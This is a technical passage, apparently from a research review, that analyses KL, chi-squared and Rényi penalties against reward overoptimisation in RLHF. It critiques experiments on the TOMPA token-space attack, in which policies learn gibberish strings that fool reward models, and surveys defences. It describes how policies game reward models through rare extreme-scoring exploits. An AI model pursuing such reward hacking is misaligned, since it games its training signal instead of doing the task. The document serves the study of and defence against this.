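Both theorems limit how far the proxy reward can rise. They contain no term for true quality, so they can't guarantee that quality improves or even stays level. A policy could satisfy either theorem while replacing every good answer with a bad one that scores the same. Zhang and colleagues claim only to prevent catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model".

A guarantee about quality needs an assumption that connects quality to the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the two have a correlation ρ above zero on responses from the reference policy. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations. They prove that

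$$G_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², limits how much of the proxy gain could have come from the part of the proxy that is unrelated to quality. When the proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 means that quality must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25 standard deviations, so an improvement in quality is no longer guaranteed.

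Order-2 Rényi divergence is related to the χ² divergence used in older work by $D_2=\log(1+\chi^2)$. Limiting one therefore limits the other, and both limits lead to the same best policy. As penalties, however, they differ greatly. Raising the chance of scores above 10,000 to 0.001 produces an order-2 Rényi divergence of 86 nats, but a χ² divergence of about $10^{37}$. For full collapse onto one string, a χ² penalty is about $\beta/q$, far larger than the $-\beta\log q$ imposed by either a Rényi or a KL penalty.

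In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, and they add a χ² penalty to it. If the highest possible reward is ten times the penalty weight β, a KL penalty alone can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The combined penalty limits the increase to roughly 11 times, up to a constant factor.

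Convenience is part of the reason for keeping the KL term alongside χ². *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for the best policy under a wide family of divergences, including KL and the combined penalty. The family excludes pure χ² because the best policy under pure χ² can set some responses' probabilities to exactly zero.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough preference data, their method achieves nearly as much true reward as any policy whose responses the reference policy covers well. But the guarantee assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward has a known range. It also includes a factor that grows exponentially with that range, and they say this growth is unavoidable under Bradley–Terry.

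The practical advantage of χ² over KL in ordinary RLHF looks small. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, tuned each penalty's weight, and ran five random seeds. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty cut it to 9.16. The median true reward was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ², a gap smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. In this test, using a penalty mattered far more than choosing between the two. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation assumption.

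That assumption barely constrains how a reward model scores token-space exploits, because the correlation is computed over the reference policy's responses and gibberish contributes almost nothing to it. A reward model can correlate very well with quality and still give a completely wrong score to a string with a probability of $e^{-1340}$. The χ² term does reflect the problem, since it would be about $e^{1330}$ for a policy that wrote that string 1% of the time. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about the policy's quality.

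## How did KL and Rényi penalties perform against the attack?

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Rényi penalties, compared them with KL in two experiments. In the first, they distorted an ordinary reward model's scores to make them heavy-tailed. In the second, they ran a version of the TOMPA attack under each penalty. In both, the gold reward rose and then fell under KL, but rose and levelled off under Rényi.

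This is how the August 2026 version of their paper describes the two designs.

| | Controlled runs | Token-space test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on chat data | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Reward model used in training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on human comparisons | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Gold scorer | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large reward model |
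| Source of extreme rewards | Scores raised to a power | Search through a token mapping |
| Training prompts | 50,000 from hh-rlhf | 5,000 from WildChat |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Longest response | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Rényi orders compared with KL | 2 to 10 | 2 and 4 |
| Penalty weight β | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

Both experiments use GRPO and reduce the reward by β times the divergence, so they test a penalty rather than the fixed limit on divergence that the theorems describe.

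### Making rewards heavy-tailed on purpose

Kwa and colleagues had found that open reward models looked light-tailed, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that theirs was any different. They created a heavy tail to see what it does to training.

They first put the proxy scores on a common scale, using the mean and spread of the scores that the reference policy's responses earned on 256 prompts. Then they raised each score to a power κ and kept its sign:

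$$\tilde r = \mathrm{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa\in\{1,6,8,10\}.$$

A power of 1 leaves the scores alone and serves as the baseline.

This function always increases, so it preserves the ranking of responses, but it greatly changes the gaps between their scores. With a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, 1 stays at 1, 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561. The transform also stretches the negative end, so −3 becomes −6,561.

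The effect on the tail follows in one line. If the original scores have a tail like a normal distribution's, then

$$\Pr(|\tilde r|\ge t)=\Pr(|r|\ge t^{1/\kappa})\le 2\exp\!\big(-t^{2/\kappa}/K^2\big).$$

The Weibull parameter θ therefore drops from 2 to 2/κ, which is 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 for the three powers. All three values are well inside the heavy-tailed range, where the theorems predict problems for the KL penalty.

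The transform can change the ranking of policies even though it preserves the ranking of responses. Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 1.5, while another writes a response that scores 3 once in a hundred times and otherwise scores 0. On the original scores, the first policy averages 1.5 and the second 0.03. After the transform with a power of 8, the first averages about 26 and the second about 66. Training on the transformed scores therefore favours the second policy, which relies on rare high scores.

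GRPO's standardisation changes how this plays out. Here is one group of four responses, with advantages before and after a power of 8.

| Original score | Advantage | Transformed score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.34 | 0.004 | −0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.45 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 1.5 | +0.45 | 25.6 | −0.42 |
| 2.0 | +1.34 | 256 | +1.72 |

After the transform, GRPO makes the third response less likely instead of more likely, even though its rank is the same. Each group becomes close to winner-takes-all, except that in a group with one very bad response, GRPO mostly learns to avoid that response.

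Zhang and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's failure partly to extreme rewards, which can dominate the policy gradient. That seems right, but with standard GRPO an extreme reward does this by shrinking the differences between the other responses' advantages, not by producing a huge advantage of its own, since no advantage in a group of four exceeds 1.73.

### What the controlled runs found

Every run started from the same fine-tuned policy and lasted up to 1,500 steps. Every ten steps, the policy answered 128 held-out prompts, and both the proxy reward model and the gold scorer rated the answers. The gold scorer is more than three times the size of the proxy and was trained on far more data, and its ratings had no effect on the policy's training.

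Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model. With the transformed rewards, the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed. The gap between proxy and gold grew clearer as κ increased, so the collapse seems related to the transform and not only to KL.

Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. When Zhang and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curve for KL with transformed rewards bent back down, while the curves for the Rényi orders kept rising, and more smoothly, over the range that the runs covered.

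The paper gives all of these results only as curves, with no final proxy or gold scores in the text. Readers therefore can't tell from the text whether the collapse under KL was a tenth of a point or ten points, or how large the differences between the Rényi orders were. Zhang and colleagues also don't report repeating the runs with different random seeds.

The KL result also looks more like ordinary overoptimisation than catastrophic Goodhart, which happens while the KL divergence is still small. In these runs the gold reward fell as the divergence grew, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found with untransformed rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies exploited the proxy while staying relatively close to the reference model. To support this, they would need to report the divergence at which the gold reward peaked and compare it with the same figure for the untransformed reward.

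Raising the rewards to a power also changed their scale, while β stayed at 1 throughout. If the original scores follow a standard normal distribution, a power of 8 increases their standard deviation from 1 to about 1,400, and a power of 10 increases it to about 26,000. If the training code subtracted the penalty from the reward before standardising, the KL penalty would have had almost no effect at the higher powers. If the code added the penalty to the loss separately, as GRPO usually does, standardising would have cancelled the change in scale. A run that only multiplied the original reward by 1,400 would have separated the effect of scale from the effect of the tail.

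The same β is also a stricter penalty at a higher order, so the policy may move less and may never reach the proxy rewards at which the gold reward fell under KL. Its gold reward curve would then keep rising because the policy stopped before that point. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues could have tuned β separately for each order, or compared runs at proxy rewards that all of them reached.

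### A diagnostic that looks at the wrong end

Zhang and colleagues checked that the transform really had fattened the tails. They used quantile plots, which set the sorted scores against those a normal distribution would give, and these bend away from a straight line at the ends. They also used the empirical moment-generating function:

$$M(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t r_i}.$$

This is an average that gives exponentially more weight to high scores when $t$ is positive and to low scores when $t$ is negative. Suppose 99 responses score 0 and one scores 10. At $t = 0.4$ the function is 1.54, and at $t = 1$ it is 221, almost all of it from the single high score. At $t = -0.4$ it is 0.99, because the high score contributes almost nothing. A score of −10 would instead have a large effect at $t = -0.4$.

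The appendix quotes its figures at $t=-0.4$, for a power of 8.

| | KL run | Order-2 Rényi run |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed $M$ divided by original $M$ | $3.2\times10^{6}$ | $8.34\times10^{13}$ |
| Growth rate of log $M$, original scores | −1.47 | −1.57 |
| Growth rate of log $M$, transformed scores | −47.5 | −91.3 |

These are the only numbers in the text from the RLHF runs, and they describe very low rewards, whereas catastrophic Goodhart depends on very high ones. The transform affects both tails of the reward distribution in the same way, so the upper tail presumably became heavier too. The quantile plots are better evidence of that than these numbers.

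The growth rate equals the average reward when each response has weight $e^{tr}$, so the transformed figure for KL comes mainly from responses that score around −47.5. Undoing the eighth power gives an original score of about −1.6, which isn't extreme. The same calculation gives about −1.8 for the order-2 run.

A shift of less than 0.2 in the original score of a few bad responses accounts for most of the 26-million-fold difference between the two runs, because the eighth power greatly magnifies small changes. Rényi has the larger number, but I wouldn't read anything into that.

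### Adding noise instead

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed in a second way, by adding noise from a Weibull distribution, shifted to have mean zero, to the clean proxy score. They set the shape parameter to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, where smaller values give heavier tails, and scaled the noise by each reward's estimated standard error.

At a shape of 0.2, about 93% of the noise draws are negative, and the rest include occasional very large bonuses that bring the average back to zero.

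In the noise runs, the gold reward again rose and levelled off, and the curves of gold against proxy reward kept rising at every noise level. The appendix lists only Rényi orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for these runs, so they include no KL comparison. The main text describes unstable behaviour under KL "across both constructions", but the paper reports nothing to support this for the noise runs.

Even with a KL run, the noise would test whether training tolerates less reliable signals, rather than test reward hacking. The noise averages zero for every response, so it leaves each policy's expected reward unchanged. If the software draws fresh noise each time it scores a response, no response reliably earns a bonus that the policy could exploit. A stable curve shows that training tolerated the noise.

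### The token-space test

In the second experiment, the extreme rewards come from errors in a real reward model, the Llama-based Skywork model that TOMPA successfully attacked. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B. Zhang and colleagues trained only a rank-32 LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the policy.

They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model and clamped any that were too high, as in the first version of TOMPA. They also left out the prompt. The original attack included it, used an 8-billion-parameter policy and allowed responses four times as long.

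When the reward model scores responses without the prompt, a string earns the same reward whatever the user asked. The policy can therefore score well by learning one string and repeating it for every user.

The penalty applies to the policy's own tokens, before the reward model reinterprets them. It measures how far the policy's text has moved from what Qwen3-1.7B would normally write.

Zhang and colleagues periodically computed the gold reward by decoding the same token numbers with the target model's tokenizer and giving the resulting text to the OpenAssistant reward model, again without the prompt. The gold reward is therefore a score for the scrambled text, not for what the policy originally wrote, and it had no effect on training.

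### Tails under attack

Zhang and colleagues plotted the moment-generating function of the target rewards for KL and for Rényi orders 2 and 4, next to the curve for a standard normal distribution, $e^{t^2/2}$. A curve that rises much faster than the normal one at positive $t$ suggests unusually many very high rewards.

Under the KL penalty, the curve grew faster than the normal curve. Under the Rényi penalty, the upper tail was closer to normal at order 2 and closer still at order 4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Rényi penalties suppress the rare, abnormally high rewards that the attack finds.

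The plot can't establish that a tail is heavy in the strict sense, because any finite set of scores has a finite moment-generating function. A heavy-tailed distribution has one that is infinite at every positive $t$.

The curve's steepness also depends on how the rewards were scaled. Normally distributed rewards with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 give $M(0.4)\approx 15$, while the standard normal gives 1.08. Unless Zhang and colleagues first shifted and rescaled the rewards, which they don't mention doing, a higher average reward under KL would by itself produce a steeper curve.

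### Target reward against gold reward

In the main result, the target reward under the KL penalty kept rising as the policy's divergence increased, while the gold reward rose and then declined. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two rewards tended to rise together, and the gold reward approached a plateau.

A plot of gold against target reward shows the same difference. In the KL run, the gold score stopped increasing with target reward at the highest target rewards. In the Rényi runs, the gold score didn't decline at high target rewards.

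Again, the results appear only as plots, with smoothed curves drawn through the individual points. The text gives no final target reward, gold reward or divergence for any of the three penalties. It also gives no attack success rate to compare with TOMPA's 97.6%, and Zhang and colleagues report no run without the penalty. The direction of the result fits the theory, but its size is hard to judge.

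### How was the divergence computed?

Zhang and colleagues define the penalty as a divergence between whole distributions over responses. Training software can't calculate this exactly, so it has to use an estimate from a few samples. They mention estimating Rényi divergence on 16 prompts when evaluating the controlled runs, but they don't give the estimator they used for the training penalty. For the implementation, they link to their code repository, SubW-Alignment.

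The choice of estimator matters much more for Rényi than for KL. Suppose a policy writes four responses. One is an exploit that is $e^{20}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, and the other three are equally likely under both. Averaging the log ratios gives a KL estimate of 5 nats. The corresponding Rényi estimate is 18.6 nats for order 2 and 19.8 for order 10, so at high orders it is nearly the largest log ratio in the sample. If the four responses don't include the exploit, all of these estimates are zero.

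A second choice is whether to compute the penalty for the whole response or token by token. The standard GRPO objective, as given by Zhang and colleagues in the TOMPA paper, sums the KL term over tokens. This works for KL because the expected sum of the token-level divergences equals the divergence for the whole response, but Rényi divergence doesn't generally add up this way.

For a rare exploit, the order-2 Rényi divergence can be far smaller when computed token by token than when computed over whole responses. Suppose the policy writes Kwa and colleagues' 133-token string, at about 10 nats per token, 1% of the time, and the first token determines whether it does. Over whole responses, the KL divergence is about 13 nats and the order-2 divergence is about 1,330. If the software instead computes the order-2 divergence at each token and averages over the policy's responses, the first token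 contributes about 1.2 nats and each later one about 0.1, for a total of roughly 14.5. A Rényi penalty computed that way would hardly be stricter than KL against this string, and the theorems about Rényi divergence wouldn't explain why the two penalties behaved so differently in training.

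## What does that test show about the penalties?

The token-space test gives modest evidence that Rényi penalties limit extreme rewards more than KL does at the same penalty weight. It doesn't show that they keep a model's answers good, and it can't show whether Rényi is a better kind of penalty or just a stronger one. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

### What the penalty pulls towards

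The penalty compares the trained policy with the reference policy on the tokens the trained policy generated, while the reward model scores those tokens after a mapping is applied. If the mapping is one-to-one, both divergences are the same before and after it.

Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to response $y$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},\qquad D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y p(y)^\alpha q(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

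Under a one-to-one mapping, each mapped response comes from exactly one original response and has the same two probabilities as that original. The mapping only relabels the terms in each sum, so neither total changes.

The test's own mapping isn't one-to-one, because clamping sends many token numbers to the same placeholder. When two responses merge into one, their probabilities add up, and for any order above 1 Hölder's inequality gives

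$$(p_1+p_2)^\alpha(q_1+q_2)^{1-\alpha}\;\le\;p_1^\alpha q_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^\alpha q_2^{1-\alpha}.$$

Merging therefore cannot raise the divergence, and the log-sum inequality gives the same result for KL. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove the data processing inequality, a general version that also covers random mappings.

Suppose the reference policy writes response A 10% of the time and response B 30% of the time, and training swaps the two figures. On the policy's own tokens, the KL divergence is 0.22 nats and the order-2 divergence is 0.43. If A and B look identical after clamping, the reward model's input hasn't changed, and both divergences measured on that input are zero. So the penalty in the test counts any drift in the reward model's input, but it can also count drift that leaves that input unchanged.

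The bigger problem is that the mapping turns the reference policy's answers into gibberish before they are scored. Staying close to the reference policy helps in ordinary RLHF because that policy writes decent answers. In this test, even a policy that hasn't moved at all produces only gibberish, so neither penalty pulls towards sensible text. More generally, Na, Na and colleagues point out in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* that KL and related measures compare probabilities only between identical tokens, and so take no account of meaning.

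Even with this strange reward, the test can still compare how well the three penalties control extremes, because all three are tested with the same one. The experiment was never meant to produce a good chatbot. Mathematically, the mapping replaces the reward $r(y)$ with another reward, $r(\Phi(y))$, and the theorems about Rényi divergence don't require a reward to make sense.

The test can't show how large the penalty on a given exploit would be in ordinary training. The penalty in the test depends on how likely the reference policy is to write the tokens that the mapping turns into the exploit, while in ordinary training it depends on how likely the policy is to write the exploit itself. A difference of one nat per token adds up to 512 nats over a full-length response.

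### Equal weights, unequal penalties

All three runs used a β of 1, but Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. Van Erven and Harremoës show that for small changes, the divergence of order α is about α times the KL divergence. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the ratio is exactly α however far apart they are. So while the policy has moved only a little, order 2 at a β of 1 is about as strict as KL at a β of 2, and order 4 is about as strict as KL at a β of 4.

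How KL and Rényi penalties compare on a rare exploit depends on how often the policy already uses it. With the string that Kwa and colleagues found, nearly all of the order-2 Rényi divergence has built up by the time the policy writes the string 0.01% of the time. Raising that rate from 1% to 2% adds 13.4 nats to the KL divergence but only 1.4 to the order-2 divergence. Training responds to the change in the penalty, not its total size, so a Rényi penalty could work very well against new exploits and badly against established ones.

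The Rényi runs may simply have moved less. As in the controlled runs, they may have stopped before reaching the target rewards at which the gold reward fell under KL. If so, stopping the KL run early or giving it a larger β would have worked just as well.

The plot of gold against target reward is the best answer to this objection, because it compares runs at the same target reward whatever their β. If the Rényi runs reached the target rewards at which gold reward fell under KL, and their own gold reward did not fall, a stronger penalty alone would explain the difference poorly. Gold reward under Rényi didn't decline at high target rewards, which suggests that the two sets of runs overlap somewhat in target reward, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the range that each run covered. Their tail plots also show fewer very high target rewards under Rényi, so there may be little overlap at the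 target rewards where gold reward fell under KL.

Using one β for every penalty stops researchers from tuning their favourite method harder than its rival. It also shows what a developer would get by swapping KL for Rényi and changing nothing else. Most developers would retune β, though. When Laidlaw and colleagues tuned KL and χ² penalties separately in ordinary RLHF, the two performed almost equally well.

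### What a higher gold score can mean

The gold scorer receives the mapped tokens as text, without the prompt. The untrained policy's text is already gibberish after the mapping, so the scorer is probably comparing gibberish with gibberish for most or all of the run.

Its score could rise because the text contains more recognisable words, or because its length has changed. The two reward models might also share an error, such as overrating a repeated phrase. The policy could in principle have learned to produce readable text, since every token in the Llama vocabulary has a counterpart in Qwen's, but nothing in the paper suggests that it did. Even if it had, a scorer that isn't given the question can't distinguish a good answer from a good paragraph about something else.

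The two scorers may not receive quite the same input either. When the policy's token number is too high, the target reward model receives a single placeholder token. The gold scorer receives text, so it gets the placeholder's name spelled out, or nothing if the decoding software drops special tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether it does. The original identity attack on this reward model filled its outputs with placeholders. If the KL run did the same, its gold score might have fallen because the text had become one repeated name, or because there was hardly any text left.

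A fall in the gold score is still easier to interpret than a rise. The gold scorer wasn't used in training and is a different kind of model from the target, so if the target's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is probably exploiting something peculiar to the target. Neither model is given the prompt, so the comparison is at least consistent. I think this makes the KL result decent evidence of reward hacking. The Rényi result is weaker, because agreement between two reward models doesn't show that nonsensical text has improved.

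The plateau would be easier to interpret if Zhang and colleagues had also run the gold scorer on GPT-5's answers without their prompts, on random tokens, and on the untrained policy's scrambled text. If, for example, GPT-5's answers scored 6 points above the scrambled text and the Rényi runs gained 0.3, the plateau would mean very little.

### Tails before and after training

The Rényi theorem assumes that the rewards of the reference policy's responses have a tail no heavier than a Weibull tail. The plots show rewards under attack from runs with three different penalties. Those runs shared a reference policy, a mapping and a reward model, so this tail was the same in all three. Any difference between the plots results from training and can't show whether the assumption held.

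Training can easily make a light-tailed reward distribution look heavy-tailed. Suppose the rewards start out normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy then learns an exploit that scores 40 points and uses it in 3% of its responses. The moment-generating function at $t=0.4$, the quantity in the plots, rises from 1.08 to about 267,000.

A policy that writes nothing but exploits can look light-tailed again. In TOMPA's finished permutation attack, the highest and lowest rewards among eight responses to a prompt differed by less than two points on average. If researchers subtracted the mean before plotting rewards like those, the curve could look light-tailed. A flatter curve under the Rényi penalty could therefore come from a policy that avoided the exploit or from one that produced nothing else. The average target reward would distinguish the two, but the paper's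 text doesn't give it.

The tails after training are still worth examining. GRPO samples from the current policy, so that policy's extreme scores are the ones that affect its updates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also shows that Rényi divergence gives tighter control over reward gains when something is known about the tails of the trained policy. Checking the tail before training would require only one large sample of mapped responses from the untrained Qwen3-1.7B.

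### How much can one extreme reward do?

Zhang and colleagues argue that extreme rewards can dominate policy updates, as in the controlled runs. GRPO limits this effect because the way it standardises scores caps a lone outlier's advantage.

The advantages in a group of $G$ responses add up to zero. If the standard deviation divides by $G$, their squares add up to $G$. Let one response have advantage $a$. The others then add up to $-a$, and their squares must add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. So

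$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

For the eight responses in the token-space test, the limit is $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove the same limit in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. They also show that as one reward grows, the other advantages all approach the same value, which is −0.38 in a group of eight. Some software divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, which lowers the maximum to 2.47 (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, 2026).

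For comparison, when scores are normally distributed, the best of eight gets an average advantage of about 1.6, just under a quarter of the group's total absolute advantage. An extreme outlier gets half, which is the maximum because the advantages must sum to zero.

Only the part of the claim about lost contrast between the other responses holds up. Li and colleagues measured this loss by shifting one score at a time in 5,000 groups of 16 saved reward-model scores. A shift of 16 standard deviations left only 3.5% of the contrast between the other responses' advantages. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) adds that an outlier can give ordinary responses advantages with the wrong sign.

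The cap weakens the link between the experiment and the theory of catastrophic Goodhart. In that theory, a response that scores 10,000 adds 10 points to the average reward even if it has only a 0.1% chance of being sampled. But under GRPO, about 99% of groups of eight would contain no such response, and in the rest its advantage would be at most 2.65.

The cap also limits how far a KL-penalised policy can drift. Suppose the loss subtracts β times the KL divergence of whole responses, separately from the advantages, and training has settled (leaving aside clipping and differences in length). Hold the advantages fixed. The settled policy must then be the one that maximises average advantage minus the penalty, because this expression is concave. Its own average advantage is zero, so its total is $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The reference policy has no penalty and an average advantage of at least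 $-\sqrt{G-1}$. Since the settled policy does at least as well,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{\beta}.$$

With a β of 1 and groups of eight, that is 2.65 nats, about the same divergence as picking the best of 37 samples. No response could become more than about 200 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A KL penalty applied this way would be very hard to defeat with a rare exploit.

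If the KL run did exploit the reward model, either the exploits were fairly common under the reference policy once mapped, or the penalty worked differently. The code may have subtracted it from the raw rewards before standardising them. It may also have penalised each token separately, ignoring how early tokens affect later ones. In that case, the same argument allows up to 5.3 nats per token, or about 2,700 for a full response. The KL penalty may therefore have failed because of how the code applied it rather than because of anything in the theorems, which would greatly change what the experiment shows.

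### Was 512 tokens enough?

TOMPA's identity attack used the same reward model and the same rule for token numbers, but its outputs outscored GPT-5's average only near their full length of 2,048 tokens. A policy that has to stop at 512 tokens can't produce that exploit, so it would have needed a different one.

It may well have found one, since the truncation test didn't establish a minimum length for exploits, and leaving out the prompt changes the reward model's input. Shorter responses also reduce the compute needed for training, and the comparison needs only enough exploitation to show a difference between the penalties. But without an unpenalised run or any final target rewards, readers can't tell whether the KL run's reward climbed to +20 or only from −17 to −10. In the second case, the test would be comparing penalties on an attack that hadn't yet succeeded.

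The attack can work even with a small policy. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the identity attack with a 1-billion-parameter policy against the Qwen-based Skywork model, with prompts included and up to 2,048 tokens per response. They kept a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. The reward still rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 they give for a reference answer, and the average response reached the length limit by step 235. That β is a thousandth of the one in the Rényi test, so the result is little evidence of how a KL penalty performs at that higher strength. It also suggests that this kind of attack lengthens responses until they reach the limit.

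### A stronger test

A better experiment would start with an unpenalised run that includes prompts and allows responses of up to 2,048 tokens. If that run doesn't score higher than good reference answers on the target reward, there is no attack for the penalties to stop.

The main comparison should use the standard text path, where the reference policy writes sensible answers and staying near it is therefore useful. But an ordinary policy may never come across the gibberish, in which case every penalty would pass the test. Tian and colleagues trained a control on ordinary decoded text with the same policy and reward model, and a function that kept the training reward below 10. Its validation reward rose by 3.2 points over 855 updates, and late in the run its answers averaged only 372 tokens, so it seems to have found nothing like the long exploit.

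Researchers could get round this by fine-tuning the starting policy to write one of TOMPA's strings in 1% of its responses. They would keep the original model as the reference and measure whether that share grows or shrinks under each penalty. A second set of runs would start at 20%.

Suppose the string scores 26 points more than a good answer, its log-probability under the reference policy is −500, and β is 1 with raw rewards. KL should then remove the string whether the policy starts out writing it 1% or 20% of the time. Order-2 Rényi should remove it at 1% but let it spread at 20%, because by then writing it more often adds little to the penalty. If so, the choice of penalty would depend on whether developers expect to catch exploits early.

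The rest of the design is fairly standard:

1. Tune β separately for KL, order 2 and order 4, with perhaps four values each.
2. Compare the runs at the same target reward, and again at the same KL divergence, measured the same way in every run. If Rényi still does better in both comparisons, a stronger penalty isn't the explanation.
3. Judge quality with people, or with a strong language model that reads the prompt and doesn't know which run an answer came from. Include answers from the reference policy, so that "no better than before" is a possible verdict.
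4. Repeat the unpenalised run and the best setting of each penalty with five random seeds. Tian and colleagues, who had one run per method, warn that variation between checkpoints or between samples from one run doesn't measure variation between seeds.

For one starting share, this comes to 12 tuning runs and 20 final runs. If each were the size of TOMPA's 1,500-step run, all 32 would need about 25 million reward-model scores. Adding the second starting share would roughly double that.

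## Which other defences have been tested against optimised inputs?

Researchers have tested most published defences against reward hacking only with ordinary reinforcement learning or with attacks that produce more or less readable text. Among the defences covered here, only the combined adversarial training by Tamber and colleagues was tested against an attack that optimises tokens directly. None of the studies reports a test against TOMPA or any other token-mapping attack, and several predate TOMPA. Any account of how these defences would handle gibberish is therefore an inference from how they work.

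### Penalising steep rewards

A KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved. Gradient regularisation ignores distance and penalises steepness. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward hack often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the response causes a large change in the score. If true quality changes smoothly, a very steep reward must be wrong somewhere nearby. Their objective is

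$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with weights $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions.

Differentiating this penalty exactly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it by computing the gradient, moving the weights a tiny step along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the difference by the step parameter. In one set of experiments, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole training step took only about 1% longer.

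They tested the method on ordinary RLHF and on school mathematics problems, where the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model that could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

| Training | RLHF win rate, 3B policy | Maths accuracy, 0.5B policy | Maths accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
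| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when trained against the judge without a penalty. With gradient regularisation, it improved by 30 points. In the smaller policy's unpenalised run, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge, so developers could use that growth as a warning.

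Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can be wrong even in a flat region. TOMPA's permutation attack may well have ended in such a region, since its responses to a given prompt all scored about the same. Gradient regularisation might slow the steep climb there, but there is no reason to expect it to pull the policy out afterwards. The theory also assumes continuous actions and a meaningful distance between responses, neither of which is easy to define for text.

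Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals, which they found leads to flatter regions. On a summarisation task, this raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. I would be wary of using this method against token-space exploits, because they show that the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as under a single KL penalty of weight $\beta/i$. Ten rounds therefore reduce a β of 1 to an effective weight of 0.1, at which a long repetitive string's 62-point advantage could outweigh its KL penalty.

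### Staying within the reward model's data

Staying near the starting policy is only a rough way of staying near the text the reward model was trained on. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, model that text directly. Their reward model keeps its original language-model output layer and learns to predict the next token in the preference data while learning to score responses. A token counts as unsupported if the model gives it a probability below 1 in 10,000.

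Dai and colleagues use PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward a partial response will eventually earn. After an unsupported token, the training target for that prediction becomes −15, whatever score the finished response receives. Supported tokens keep their normal targets. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

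Reward models do seem to go wrong more often on responses with unsupported tokens. In three ordinary PPO runs, the proxy and the gold scorer agreed on the winner in 72–76% of comparisons that involved fully supported responses, but in only 58–62% of those that involved responses with unsupported tokens, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on.

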